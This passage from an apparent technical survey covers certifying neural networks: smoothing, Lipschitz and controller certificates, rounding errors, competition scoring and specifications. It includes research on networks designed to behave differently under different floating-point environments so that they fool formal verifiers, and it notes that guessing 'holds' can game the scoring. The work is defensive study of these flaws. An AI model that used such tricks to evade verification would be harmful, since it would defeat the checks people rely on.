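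Finding g's answer also requires sampling, but far fewer copies are enough. The program abstains if the vote is too close, so an attacker may be able to make it abstain often with a change smaller than R that makes the vote nearly even.

A record of the votes is a weak certificate. A checker can confirm that the stated radius follows from the counts, but not that the random choices were properly random. The certified estimates of how many counterexamples a network has share this weakness. Publishing the random seed would let others reproduce the counts, but a dishonest producer could have tried many seeds and kept the best. The checker must therefore trust the sampling or repeat it with its own random numbers, which takes as much computation as the original run.

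An unlucky sample can also produce a wrong certificate. An error rate of 0.1% per image would mean ten wrong certificates in 10,000 on average. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical, and say that reducing it would take many more samples. But when the vote is unanimous, tripling the samples cuts the chance of error to one in a billion at the same radius. The computation that sampling requires and the need to trust the sampling seem to be more serious drawbacks.

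### Certified accuracy in 2026

Hu and colleagues report that their network, LipNeXt, achieves higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz methods on nearly every measure they compared. They train its orthogonal matrices directly and replace convolutions with one-pixel shifts. The table shows the share of test images that LipNeXt classified correctly and certified at each distance.

| Test images | Parameters | Accuracy | Distance 0.14 | Distance 0.28 | Distance 0.42 | Distance 1 |
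|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 0.14 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

Extra training data accounts for part of the CIFAR results. Hu and colleagues added images from a generative model for those two rows, because larger versions of LipNeXt lost certified accuracy without them. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain needs twice as much data as the last.

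Enlarging the network also raises certified accuracy, but slowly. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening LipNeXt from 64 million to a billion parameters raised certified accuracy at distance 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On the full data set at distance 0.14, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt was only half a point ahead of BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, when BRONet was trained with generated images, and 3.6 points ahead when it was trained without them.

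At distance 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 22.4% is below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues achieved with smoothing in 2019. Their smoothed network had an ordinary accuracy of 57%. They tested only 500 images, and their certificates are statistical, but the gap is large. Later work has improved smoothing further by using diffusion models to remove the noise before classification. Deterministic certificates at this distance therefore still give much lower accuracy than smoothing, although checking one takes a single run of the network instead of 100,000.

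These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones for changes to each pixel. Changing every number in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 2/255 moves it a distance of 0.43, slightly further than the largest distance for CIFAR-10 in the table.

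## Certificates for networks that act over time

Property 3 of the collision-avoidance benchmark concerns a single advisory. It rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, but it doesn't show that the two aircraft will miss each other. That depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move in between. A controller runs repeatedly, and each output changes the state it receives as its next input.

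Write x for the state, a list of numbers such as a drone's position, tilt and speed. The dynamics f give the next state from the current state and the controller's action π(x), so one step of the whole loop is

g(x) = f(x, π(x))

A trajectory is the sequence x, g(x), g(g(x)) and so on. A verifier could prove a claim about the first 100 steps by chaining 100 copies of the controller and the dynamics into one large network. But the relaxation errors tend to build up from copy to copy, and the proof covers only those 100 steps. A claim about all future steps needs induction. The usual method is to find a function on states and prove, for every x, a condition that compares the function's value at x with its value at g(x). Checking this condition involves only one step of the loop, however long the system runs.

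### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V proves that trajectories converge to a target state x\*. It is zero at x\*, positive everywhere else, and shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

By induction, after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so it tends to zero. If V is close to zero only near x\*, the state tends to x\*.

A simple example is a system whose state is a single number x and whose next state is 0.5·x + 0.25·ReLU(x), with V(x) = |x|. The proof needs a single case split, on the sign of x. A positive x becomes 0.75·x and a negative x becomes 0.5·x, so each step multiplies V by 0.75 or 0.5. The condition therefore holds with κ = 0.25, and every trajectory tends to zero. From any start between −1 and 1, the state is within 0.01 of zero after 17 steps.

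The same V fails on another stable system, whose next state is 0.25·ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(x). Starting from 1, its trajectory is −2, 0.5, −1, 0.25 and so on. Any two steps together halve the state, so every trajectory tends to zero, but |x| doubles whenever x is positive. The failure of |x| tells us nothing about stability. A better choice is

V(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

At x = 1, V falls from 3 to 2, and at x = −1 it falls from 1 to 0.75. Since V and the system both scale with x, these two checks cover every state, and the condition again holds with κ = 0.25.

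Most real controllers can stabilise a system only from some states, because motors have limited strength. The set of states from which trajectories converge is the region of attraction. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, certify part of it using a box B around the target and a level ρ. For every x in B, at least one of these must be true:

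- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and g(x) is in B

If a trajectory starts in B with V below ρ, the second condition applies. The next state is then also in B with V below ρ, so the condition applies at every step and the trajectory converges.

Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, then kept only the largest level set of V that fitted inside it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, each step moves the state a tenth of the way to the centre of a square, and V is the squared distance from the centre. The older method certifies only the largest disc that fits inside the square, while the new condition certifies the whole square.

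### Invariants and barrier functions

An inductive invariant can prove that a system is safe even if the system doesn't converge. It is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and any step from a state in the set ends in the set. Every trajectory therefore starts in the set and stays there, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

A safety claim can be true without being inductive. Suppose the second system above starts between 0 and 1, and that states of −4 or below are unsafe. No trajectory goes below −2, so the system is safe. But the set of all states above −4 is not an invariant, because it contains 3, and the state after 3 is −6. The one-step condition covers every state in the set, even those like 3 that no trajectory reaches. The smaller set from −3 to 1 is an invariant, because its positive states move to between −2 and 0 and its negative states move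 to between 0 and 0.75.

A barrier function h describes such a set. Its value is at least zero inside the set and negative at every unsafe state. The one-step condition is that h(g(x)) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) ≥ 0. In the example, we can take h(x) = 3 − V(x), where V is the Lyapunov function above, because V(x) ≤ 3 exactly when x lies between −3 and 1.

For systems that move continuously, the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* requires h to change at a rate of at least −α·h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, for some positive constant α. So h may fall, but it must slow down as it approaches zero and can never become negative. The tutorial also covers control barrier functions, which require only that some allowed action meets this condition at each state. A control barrier function therefore shows that a safe action always exists, but not that the network will choose it.

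### Ranking functions

A ranking function proves that a system eventually reaches a goal. It assigns each state a nonnegative integer, and every step before the goal lowers that number by at least 1. A system that starts at rank 61 must therefore reach its goal within 61 steps. A real number that falls at every step isn't enough, because |x| does so in the first example, yet a trajectory that starts at 1 never reaches zero.

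*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small circuit. A six-bit counter c starts at 0 and goes up by 1 on each tick. Signal a is on while c is below 60, and signal b is on when c is exactly 60. The property is that b eventually comes on and a stays on until then. The rank 61 − c falls on every tick while the circuit waits for b. The proof also needs the invariant that c is at most 60 while the circuit is waiting, because if the circuit could still be waiting when c is 61, both signals would be off and the property would be false.

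For more complicated properties, the method adds an automaton that detects violations. Some of its states are marked, and a run violates the property only if it visits marked states infinitely often. Inside the invariant, the rank must never rise, and it must fall on every step out of a marked state. Since the rank can fall only finitely many times, a run can visit marked states only finitely often, so no run violates the property.

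### Supermartingales

When the next state is partly random, even a good controller may have unlucky runs. A supermartingale is a non-negative function V whose average over the possible next states is at most V(x), its value at the current state x, though V need not fall on every run.

If V is at least 1 at every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of V. The proof freezes each run when it first becomes unsafe. By induction, the average of V after any number of steps is still at most its starting value. V is at least 1 for each frozen run and at least 0 for the others, so the share of frozen runs is at most the starting value of V.

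For example, suppose the state doubles with probability 1/4 and halves with probability 3/4, and that 10 or more is unsafe. With V(x) = |x|/10, the average next value is (2/4 + 3/8)·V(x), or 0.875·V(x), so the condition holds. If the state starts at 1, the probability that it ever becomes unsafe is at most V(1) = 1/10. The true probability is 1/81, so this bound is also valid but loose.

A similar function V shows that a random system reaches a goal. If V falls on average by at least a fixed amount d at each step before the goal, the system reaches the goal with probability 1, and the average number of steps it takes is at most the starting value of V divided by d.

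### Training a certificate

For a complicated system, a good V is hard to guess, so researchers often train one as a neural network together with the controller. Yang and colleagues build V from a network φ and an adjustable matrix M:

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x\*)| + (sum of the absolute entries of M·(x − x\*))

They construct M so that the last term is positive everywhere except at x\*. V is then zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the weights of φ are, which leaves only the one-step condition to establish. The training loop is:

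1. Train the controller and V to satisfy the one-step condition on a finite list of states.
2. Search for a state that violates the condition.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the list and return to step 1.
4. If it finds none, run a verifier to prove the condition for every state.

The second system shows how the loop works. Let V(x) = a·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), require κ = 0.25, and start with a = 1. The search finds a violation at x = 1, where V rises from 1 to 2. Fixing it requires 2 ≤ 0.75·a, so suppose training sets a = 4. The search then finds a violation at x = −1, where V stays at 1 instead of falling to 0.75. Fixing this one requires 0.25·a ≤ 0.75, so a can be at most 3. Training then sets a = 3, which satisfies both conditions, and the search finds no more violations.

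Some earlier methods used a complete solver in step 2, which made every round slow. Yang and colleagues use a gradient attack instead and run the verifier only after training. Since an attack can miss violations, the guarantee comes entirely from the final verification.

The loop also has a trivial solution. If V is at least ρ almost everywhere, the condition holds for almost every state regardless of the controller, but the certified region shrinks to nearly nothing. The training objective therefore has to reward a large region.

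The tutorial also notes that the loop usually needs a carefully designed starting point and that the resulting networks may be hard to verify, because satisfying the condition at individual states doesn't make the verifier's bounds tight. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) also trains on certified bounds computed over boxes of states. Its program splits boxes that still fail, and after training it passes the whole list of boxes to α,β-CROWN as a starting point.

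### The search over states

Control researchers usually call V itself a certificate. But a simple program can't quickly confirm the result from V alone, because the one-step condition must hold at infinitely many states. V replaces a search over trajectories with a search over states, and that search can still take hours.

The condition has the same form as the properties in earlier sections. The input set is the box B, and the "network" is a single computation containing the controller, the dynamics and two copies of V. The dynamics often include sines, cosines and products, so α,β-CROWN needs linear upper and lower bounds for those as well as for ReLUs. It splits the box until the bounds on every piece are tight enough to prove the condition.

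The table compares the verification times of Yang and colleagues with those of Shi and colleagues, who trained their own controllers. The last two columns are for Shi and colleagues' controllers. The final column gives the estimated volume of the certified region as a fraction of the volume of the box.

| System | Numbers in the state | Time, Yang | Time, Shi | Boxes visited in verification | Share of box certified |
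|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 12 | 88% |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 60,079 | 58% |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 134,187 | 52% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | – | 2.7 s | 17,940 | 8% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 16 s | 41 million | 0.9% |
| Quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 154 million | 1.0% |
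| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.7 billion | 0.1% |

All the motion is in a vertical or horizontal plane. In the two systems with incomplete measurements, a second network estimates the state, and the estimation errors count as extra state variables.

The networks are tiny. In the lidar system of Yang and colleagues, the controller and the estimator each have two hidden layers of eight neurons, and V is a quadratic function. The bottleneck is the number of state dimensions, since halving every side of an eight-dimensional box already produces 256 smaller boxes. Both papers name this as their main limitation, and neither goes beyond eight dimensions.

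The certified share falls sharply in the larger systems, partly because of geometry and partly because of the method. Even a ball that touches every side of an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6% of it. The method also leaves out states that probably converge. The certified region for Yang and colleagues' lidar controller filled less than a thousandth of one percent of its box, but in simulation the controller steered the drone to a constant height from most states in the box. Most of those states probably do converge, although V doesn't prove it.

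Without reusing the training boxes, α,β-CROWN had not finished on the lidar system after 12 hours. Total time, including training, fell from about 9 hours to 2.8 for the lidar system but rose from 1.24 hours to 1.51 for the quadrotor without lidar. The tutorial reports a more modest gain from certified training, a fivefold increase in verification speed on the quadrotor, but doesn't describe the comparison.

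The condition is hardest to prove near the target, where both sides approach zero, so the bounds must be very tight. One example in the tutorial adds a small tolerance and requires only that V(g(x)) < 0.9·V(x) + 0.000001. This proves slightly less than convergence, because the inequality forces V to fall towards 0.00001 but not to shrink further once it is below that level.

Verification code can also search the wrong set of states. Yang and colleagues found such an error in the code for an earlier method by Wu and colleagues, who had reported success on the vertical take-off aircraft. The code should have skipped only states where all six numbers were within 0.1 of zero, but it skipped every state where at least one was. If each number ranges from −1 to 1, this excludes about 47% of the box. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, training on this system no longer succeeded.

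A separate checker would have caught this error if it had tested whether the proof covered the whole region. To do so, the checker would need a complete certificate, containing both V and a proof of the one-step condition. Marabou's proof trees for CERSYVE, a benchmark of learned safety conditions for controllers, show that verifiers can produce such proofs for some systems. For the lidar quadrotor, a record of which side the verifier halved at each split might take up about a gigabyte. But the checker would have to recompute the bounds for more than a billion boxes, which might take almost as long as verification.

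### Neural certificates for hardware

In hardware verification, the system is an ordinary digital circuit, and the neural network is only part of the proof. A badly trained network can therefore make the proof fail without affecting how the circuit works.

*Neural Model Checking* (2024) introduced this approach for properties that need a ranking function. The method trains a tiny feed-forward network on simulated runs of the circuit, then uses existing solvers to check the ranking conditions for every state. It scaled better than traditional tools. Finding a certificate usually takes longer than checking it, but here checking took most of the computing time because the check is itself a search.

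Giacobbe and colleagues extended the approach to safety. A single network provides both parts of the proof. The invariant is the set of states where the network's output is at most some threshold, and within that set the output is the rank. Their loop starts with no data. One solver chooses weights that fit the examples so far, and a second looks for a starting state or a single step that breaks the conditions. If no weights fit the examples, the loop tries a larger network, up to a preset limit.

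They compared their method with the fastest existing tool on each of 634 tasks. On properties that need only a ranking function, their method was faster on 66% of tasks and at least ten times faster on 46%. On properties that also need an invariant, it was faster on 61% and at least 10,000 times faster on 27%. On pure safety properties it only matched the best tools, but those tasks left little room for improvement, since every method finished 80% of them in under a second.

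These circuits have finitely many states, each a list of bits. When the second solver reports that no violation exists, it could in principle log a proof of the kind SAT solvers produce. The network and that log together would make a complete certificate.

### Dependence on a model of the environment

All of these guarantees concern g, which includes the dynamics f as well as the network. Shi and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known. Their pendulum model has a mass of 0.15, a length of 0.5 and a friction of 0.1, and it moves in steps of 0.05 seconds. If the real pendulum is heavier, or if its motion between steps matters, the proof does not cover it.

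Because V shrinks at each step, the certificate can tolerate small errors in the model. In the first example, if the real next state differs from the model's by at most 0.2·|x|, then |x| still shrinks to at most 0.95 of its value at each step. With errors above 0.25·|x|, |x| could grow.

The tutorial goes further by adding a disturbance w to the dynamics, such as wind. The verifier treats w as an extra input and proves

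V(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w)

where ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance and is never more than ν. If ν ≤ κ·ρ, a system that starts with V at most ρ stays there, because the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)·ρ + κ·ρ = ρ. As before, the verifier must also confirm that the next state stays in the box.

For the first example with |w| up to 0.1, the next value of |x| is at most 0.75·|x| + 0.1. The state may never settle at zero, but if it starts within 0.4 of zero, it stays within that range. The tutorial reports no experiments with this version. The extra inputs make the search larger, and the limit on w is an assumption about the environment. Supermartingales require a similar assumption about the probabilities.

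When nobody can write down a system's dynamics, engineers can train a network on data to predict them and verify the controller together with that network. The proof then covers only the learned model, so applying it to the real system also requires a bound on the model's errors. Measurements at a finite number of states cannot provide that bound on their own.

A monitor can also compute V at each step while the system is running and raise an alarm if V does not decrease as the certificate guarantees, which would mean the model is wrong at that state. The alarm comes after the error has happened, so it is useful only if a safe fallback is still available.

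The objection is weaker for circuits, because the model is the design and the verifier can allow the inputs to take any value at each tick. The manufactured chip may still differ from the design. The objection is much stronger for controllers that rely on cameras. In the lidar example, a short formula uses the drone's height and tilt to calculate the distance along each ray, and the measurements contain no noise. A similar proof for a camera would need a formula that maps each state of the world to pixels.

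## Rounding errors, specifications and the network that runs

Even a proof that covers only the network, and not its surroundings, is about a function on real numbers. But the verifier and the computer that later runs the network both round their results, usually in different ways. An exact checker catches mistakes caused by rounding in the verifier, but not those caused by rounding in the deployed network. Even without rounding, the property in the file might differ from the one its author meant.

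### How rounding changes a sum

A floating-point number stores a fixed number of digits and an exponent, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. In the common 64-bit format, the next number after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses this to show that the order of addition can change the result. Evaluated from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, because 2^53 + 1 is rounded to 2^53. Reordered as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, the sum gives the correct answer, 1. Precision can also change the result, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

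Suppose a checker that uses 64-bit floating-point arithmetic tests a Farkas vector, and the largest value of the combined row is 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 − 0.5. The true value is 0.5, so the vector proves nothing, but the checker computes −0.5 and accepts it.

Numbers that large are rare in a network. For numbers between 1 and 2, one 32-bit rounding changes the result by less than a ten-millionth, although the errors build up over many operations. They matter mostly when a bound is close to the threshold. If the lowest margin is really −0.000001 and the verifier's accumulated error is 0.000002, the verifier can compute a positive margin and report that a false property holds. (Rounding can also make a checker reject valid conclusions, as with Marabou's 77 failed leaves.)

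### Real-number proofs and deployed networks

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce. Checking a proof with exact fractions gives only theoretical soundness, unless the deployed network also calculates exactly. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), knew of no deep learning library that calculates exactly.

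The deployed network can violate a property that the real-number network satisfies. An input that is a counterexample for the real-number network can also stop being one when the deployed network rounds its scores. Cordeiro and colleagues report that this has happened on some of the competition's benchmarks.

It is also hard to pin down which calculation the deployed network performs. ONNX, the standard file format for networks, doesn't record the order of operations. Cordeiro and colleagues list several ways in which software then fills in the details:

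- It divides a sum among processor cores, which may finish in a different order on each run.
- It picks one of several algorithms for a convolution, depending on the workload.
- It merges neighbouring layers to save time or memory.

The same file can therefore give slightly different outputs on two computers, or in two runs on one computer.

### Verdicts that turned out to be wrong

Isac and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs because both rounding and programming errors can make a verdict wrong. There is evidence for each.

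Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on a commercial optimisation program. They took 32 MNIST digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, and ran the networks with five PyTorch implementations of convolution. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found an input that the network misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled out any such input. The fastest implementation, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

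Jia and Rinard adjusted the images until the network was only just robust according to MIPVerify, so these figures don't estimate how often MIPVerify is wrong on ordinary images. They also don't always show whether rounding in MIPVerify led to a wrong result for the real-number network, or whether that result was correct and PyTorch's rounding caused the misclassification.

The incomplete verifier CROWN did better on the MNIST digits. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images but for none of the borderline versions. Its bounds are loose, so the properties it proves usually hold with some margin for rounding errors. That margin isn't guaranteed to be large enough, though, and Jia and Rinard also produced networks on which CROWN's claims were false.

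Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on networks they had designed to behave differently in different computing environments. One network classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on the same graphics-processor software throughout, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. They tried each configuration on four networks, and every configuration certified some images as robust on at least two of those networks without detecting the hidden behaviour.

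One of the networks that fooled every configuration didn't misbehave in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tested, although some order of addition would have made it do so. They designed all these networks to deceive verifiers, so the results don't suggest that an ordinary trained network would change so drastically. The results matter most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a verifier to decide whether to use it.

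The false proofs that Zhou and colleagues found with SoundnessBench had a different cause. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" all ten false properties of two networks because they computed their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling. This operation slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. The library calculated them as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds, without warning, for networks in which the window moves by a different distance. The developers have since fixed the error. Before the fix, comparing the two tools' results would not have exposed it, because both gave the same false answer.

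The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported that 29 of 30 false properties held on three other networks. Its developers suspected a fault in how it worked with an external optimiser, but the exact cause is unknown. In that year's competition, Marabou had also reported that every property in the vision transformer benchmark held. No other tool found a counterexample, and Marabou's results were only later found to be unsound.

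A certificate would expose errors of this kind if the checker had its own correct rule for each operation. A checker that used the faulty library's pooling rule would have accepted the false proofs.

### Bounds that allow for rounding

A program can keep its bounds valid by rounding outward, which means rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, the addition gives the interval [2^53, 2^53 + 2], and the subtraction gives [0, 2], which contains both the true value of 1 and the rounded value of 0.

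Suppose the verifier adds the terms in the order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1. Every step is exact, so the interval is [1, 1]. This interval contains the real-number value, but a deployed program that uses the other order outputs 0, which lies outside it. Szász and colleagues prove that outward-rounded intervals always contain the real-number value. They also contain the deployed value if the verifier uses the same order and precision as the deployed network, but otherwise they can exclude it. The linear bounds in CROWN and similar methods have the same limitation.

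When the order of addition can vary from run to run, the bound has to hold for every order. Szász and colleagues show that adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest result, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

A cruder bound avoids this search. In a sum of n products, each term goes through at most n roundings, one for the multiplication and the rest for the additions. The total error is therefore at most about n·u times the sum of the terms' absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 6 × 10^−8, so for a unit with 784 inputs, n·u is about 0.00005. The bound holds for any order of addition, but not for algorithms that compute different intermediate values, such as some fast convolution algorithms. Later layers can magnify the error.

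An error bound like this lets us choose a safety margin that is guaranteed to be large enough. If every score of the deployed network is within e of its real-number value, and an exact certificate shows that the correct class leads by more than 2e, the deployed network also chooses that class. The *Spec2Weights* theorem mentioned earlier also fills this gap between the real-number network and the deployed one.

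A safety margin is a guess unless it is based on a proven error bound. Jia and Rinard consider verifying robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming it only up to 0.09999, but they object that an unsound verifier can be wrong by far more than this margin. For example, MIPVerify has returned "not a number" on networks with some of their weights removed. A fixed margin on the scores is no safer, because whoever supplies the network can multiply all its scores by a large constant, which multiplies the rounding errors too.

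Because a bound on rounding errors depends on how the network runs, Jia and Rinard recommend that developers state which implementations their verifier's results cover. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, have moved towards this by narrowing their claim of floating-point soundness. They named no hardware in their description for the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, but in the 2026 version they limit the claim to CPUs, which excludes GPUs.

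Another approach is to verify the deployed program itself, including its order of operations and its rounding. Tools that verify ordinary software can do this in principle, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that the size and complexity of neural network code make it difficult. Automated testing works better on such code but can't prove that no counterexample exists.

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem with order, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no value exceeds the format's range. Many deployed networks are already quantised, storing numbers as small integers, usually with 8 bits. A verifier for such a network has to reason about integers, so it needs different methods from a verifier for real numbers. The binarised networks described earlier are the extreme case of quantisation.

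Jia and Rinard also suggest a way to keep floating-point hardware and still get exact results. If every weight and hidden value is a multiple of 1/8, then every product, and so any sum of products, is a multiple of 1/64. If the rounding error is always less than 1/128, the program can round the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/64 and recover the exact answer on any hardware. An exact certificate then covers the deployed network, provided the certificate describes the network with these restrictions. The drawback is that the network becomes coarser, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied training and verification much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

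### How the competition judges answers

Rounding also affects how the organisers of the annual competition check counterexamples, because the tool that found a counterexample and the program that tests it may round differently. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could therefore prove the original property while another received credit for violating a relaxed version of it.

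This can happen with the small network. Suppose a counterexample must have x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] and y of at least 2.00005. None exists, because y never exceeds 2 for those inputs. But if the organisers tolerated an error of 0.0001 in the inputs, they would have to accept x1 = 1.0001 and x2 = 0, where y is 2.0002.

Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and sort the result into one of three classes:

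- If the output also satisfies the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct.
- If the output misses by at most 10^−4, the counterexample is "correct with tolerance". The tool gets full points, but the organisers can't use the counterexample to penalise a tool that reported "holds".
- Otherwise, the counterexample is invalid.

In the example, the organisers would now reject an input with x1 = 1.0001. The input (1, 0) satisfies the limits exactly and gives y = 2, which comes within 0.00005 of violating the property, so it counts as correct with tolerance. A tool that submits this input and a tool that proves the property would both get full points, although only the second is right.

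Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds. Using one fixed version makes the results reproducible, but a different program might give a different result in a borderline case. A verifier could therefore prove a true property of the real-number network and still lose points because rounding in the reference program pushed an output just past the threshold.

As in 2025, a correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. A tool that guesses "holds" therefore gains points on average if its chance of being penalized is below 1 in 16. The chance of being penalized is lower than the chance of being wrong.

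The 2026 rules don't require proof of a "holds" verdict. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and reports "holds" if none of the outputs it finds violates the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still received credit for 204 of them, with only two penalties overall.

The published counts of incorrect results don't show how many false proofs there were, because they also include missing counterexamples. Agate, a new tool, accounted for 955 of the 1,135 incorrect results. Its developer attributes its poor score partly to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

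### Ambiguous specifications

The competition's format for properties is VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 had no precise definition and no standard parser (the program that reads a file and works out its structure). Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files.

Version 1.0 also requires authors to describe a counterexample instead of the property itself, which makes mistakes easy. Robustness for class c fails if any other class scores at least as high as c, so the author has to join the comparisons with "or". If the author writes "and", an input counts as a counterexample only if every other class scores at least as high as c. There may be no such input even if the network is easy to fool, in which case a verifier would correctly report UNSAT and a checker would correctly accept the certificate. Such mistakes are hard to spot, because a property that takes one line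 of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes.

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, strict types, and ready-made parsers for several programming languages. It also supports nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came with a 2.0 version, although tools fell back on version 1.0 when a feature was unsupported.

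The new format makes the property clearer but doesn't fully define how to interpret the network file. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation describes convolution in a single sentence, without a formula, and refers to other libraries for the details of several other operations. A developer who guesses a detail wrongly may verify a different network. A working group is preparing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

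### From the formal property to the intended one

Even an unambiguous property is about the numbers that enter and leave the network, while people care about what those numbers represent. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the embedding gap.

Image classifiers often rescale their inputs. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a program subtracts the average and divides by 0.25 before passing the image to the network. If the specification lets each network input change by up to 0.01, the proof covers brightness changes of only up to 0.0025. Reading it as covering brightness changes of up to 0.01 would overstate the range by a factor of four.

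A yes-or-no input causes a different problem. Developers may code "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, but checking the two cases separately slows verification, so specifications usually allow every value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither yes nor no. Proofs remain valid, because a proof for the whole range also covers 0 and 1.

For images, the intended property is usually that the classification stays the same under any change a person would ignore. Local robustness is only a stand-in for this. With ε = 0.1, a proof covers faint noise of any pattern and a slight brightening of the whole image. It doesn't cover moving the image sideways by one pixel, which a person would hardly notice, because that can change a pixel on a sharp edge from 0 to 1.

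Increasing ε doesn't solve this. At ε = 0.5, a perturbation can turn every image into the same uniform grey, since every brightness between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. No classifier can then be robust at two images of different classes, because it would have to assign the grey image to both classes.

A robustness proof also covers only the inputs near an image. Nobody has precisely defined all the images that a network will receive in use, so specifications cover small regions around images in a data set, and a new photograph almost certainly lies outside all of them.

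Some newer languages let authors write properties in terms closer to the ones they care about. In CAISAR and Vehicle, an author can define robustness once and apply it to a whole data set, and the software produces the queries for the verifier. Vehicle can also export the result to the proof assistant Agda, where the author can prove properties of the larger program that uses the network. Cordeiro and colleagues divide such a proof into three steps:

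1. The network satisfies a property of its numerical inputs and outputs.
2. Given how the program converts between those numbers and the things they represent, the network also satisfies a property stated in real-world terms.
3. Given that property, the whole program behaves as required.

A certificate for the network covers only step 1, and no proof can show that the requirement is the right one. For Property 3 of the collision-avoidance network, someone has to decide which angles and distances count as "directly ahead", and the proof gives no guarantee for an intruder just outside those limits.

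## Whether certificates can reach large models

The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with public weights, has about 500 times as many. Faster computers and tighter relaxations can help with size, but a verifier also needs a mathematical definition of the property it checks. For an aircraft controller, "directly ahead" can be defined as a few intervals on five measurements. For a language model, people want to know things like whether it will ever help someone write malicious code, and nobody has a mathematical definition of that.

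### Certificates for attention

Language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Each token enters as a list of numbers called its embedding. An attention head updates one token, the query, in three steps. It computes a score for each token by multiplying that token's numbers with the query's. It then applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Finally, it computes a value from each token and outputs the weighted average of these values.

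Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that attention is hard to certify because of the multiplication in its scores, rather than the exponentials and division in softmax. With a fixed query, each score is a linear function of the other token's numbers, and a program can find the head's exact worst case in polynomial time. If the query can vary too, the scores contain products of unknowns, and finding the worst case is NP-hard even for two tokens. Once the scores can move by a constant amount, even approximating the worst case is hard.

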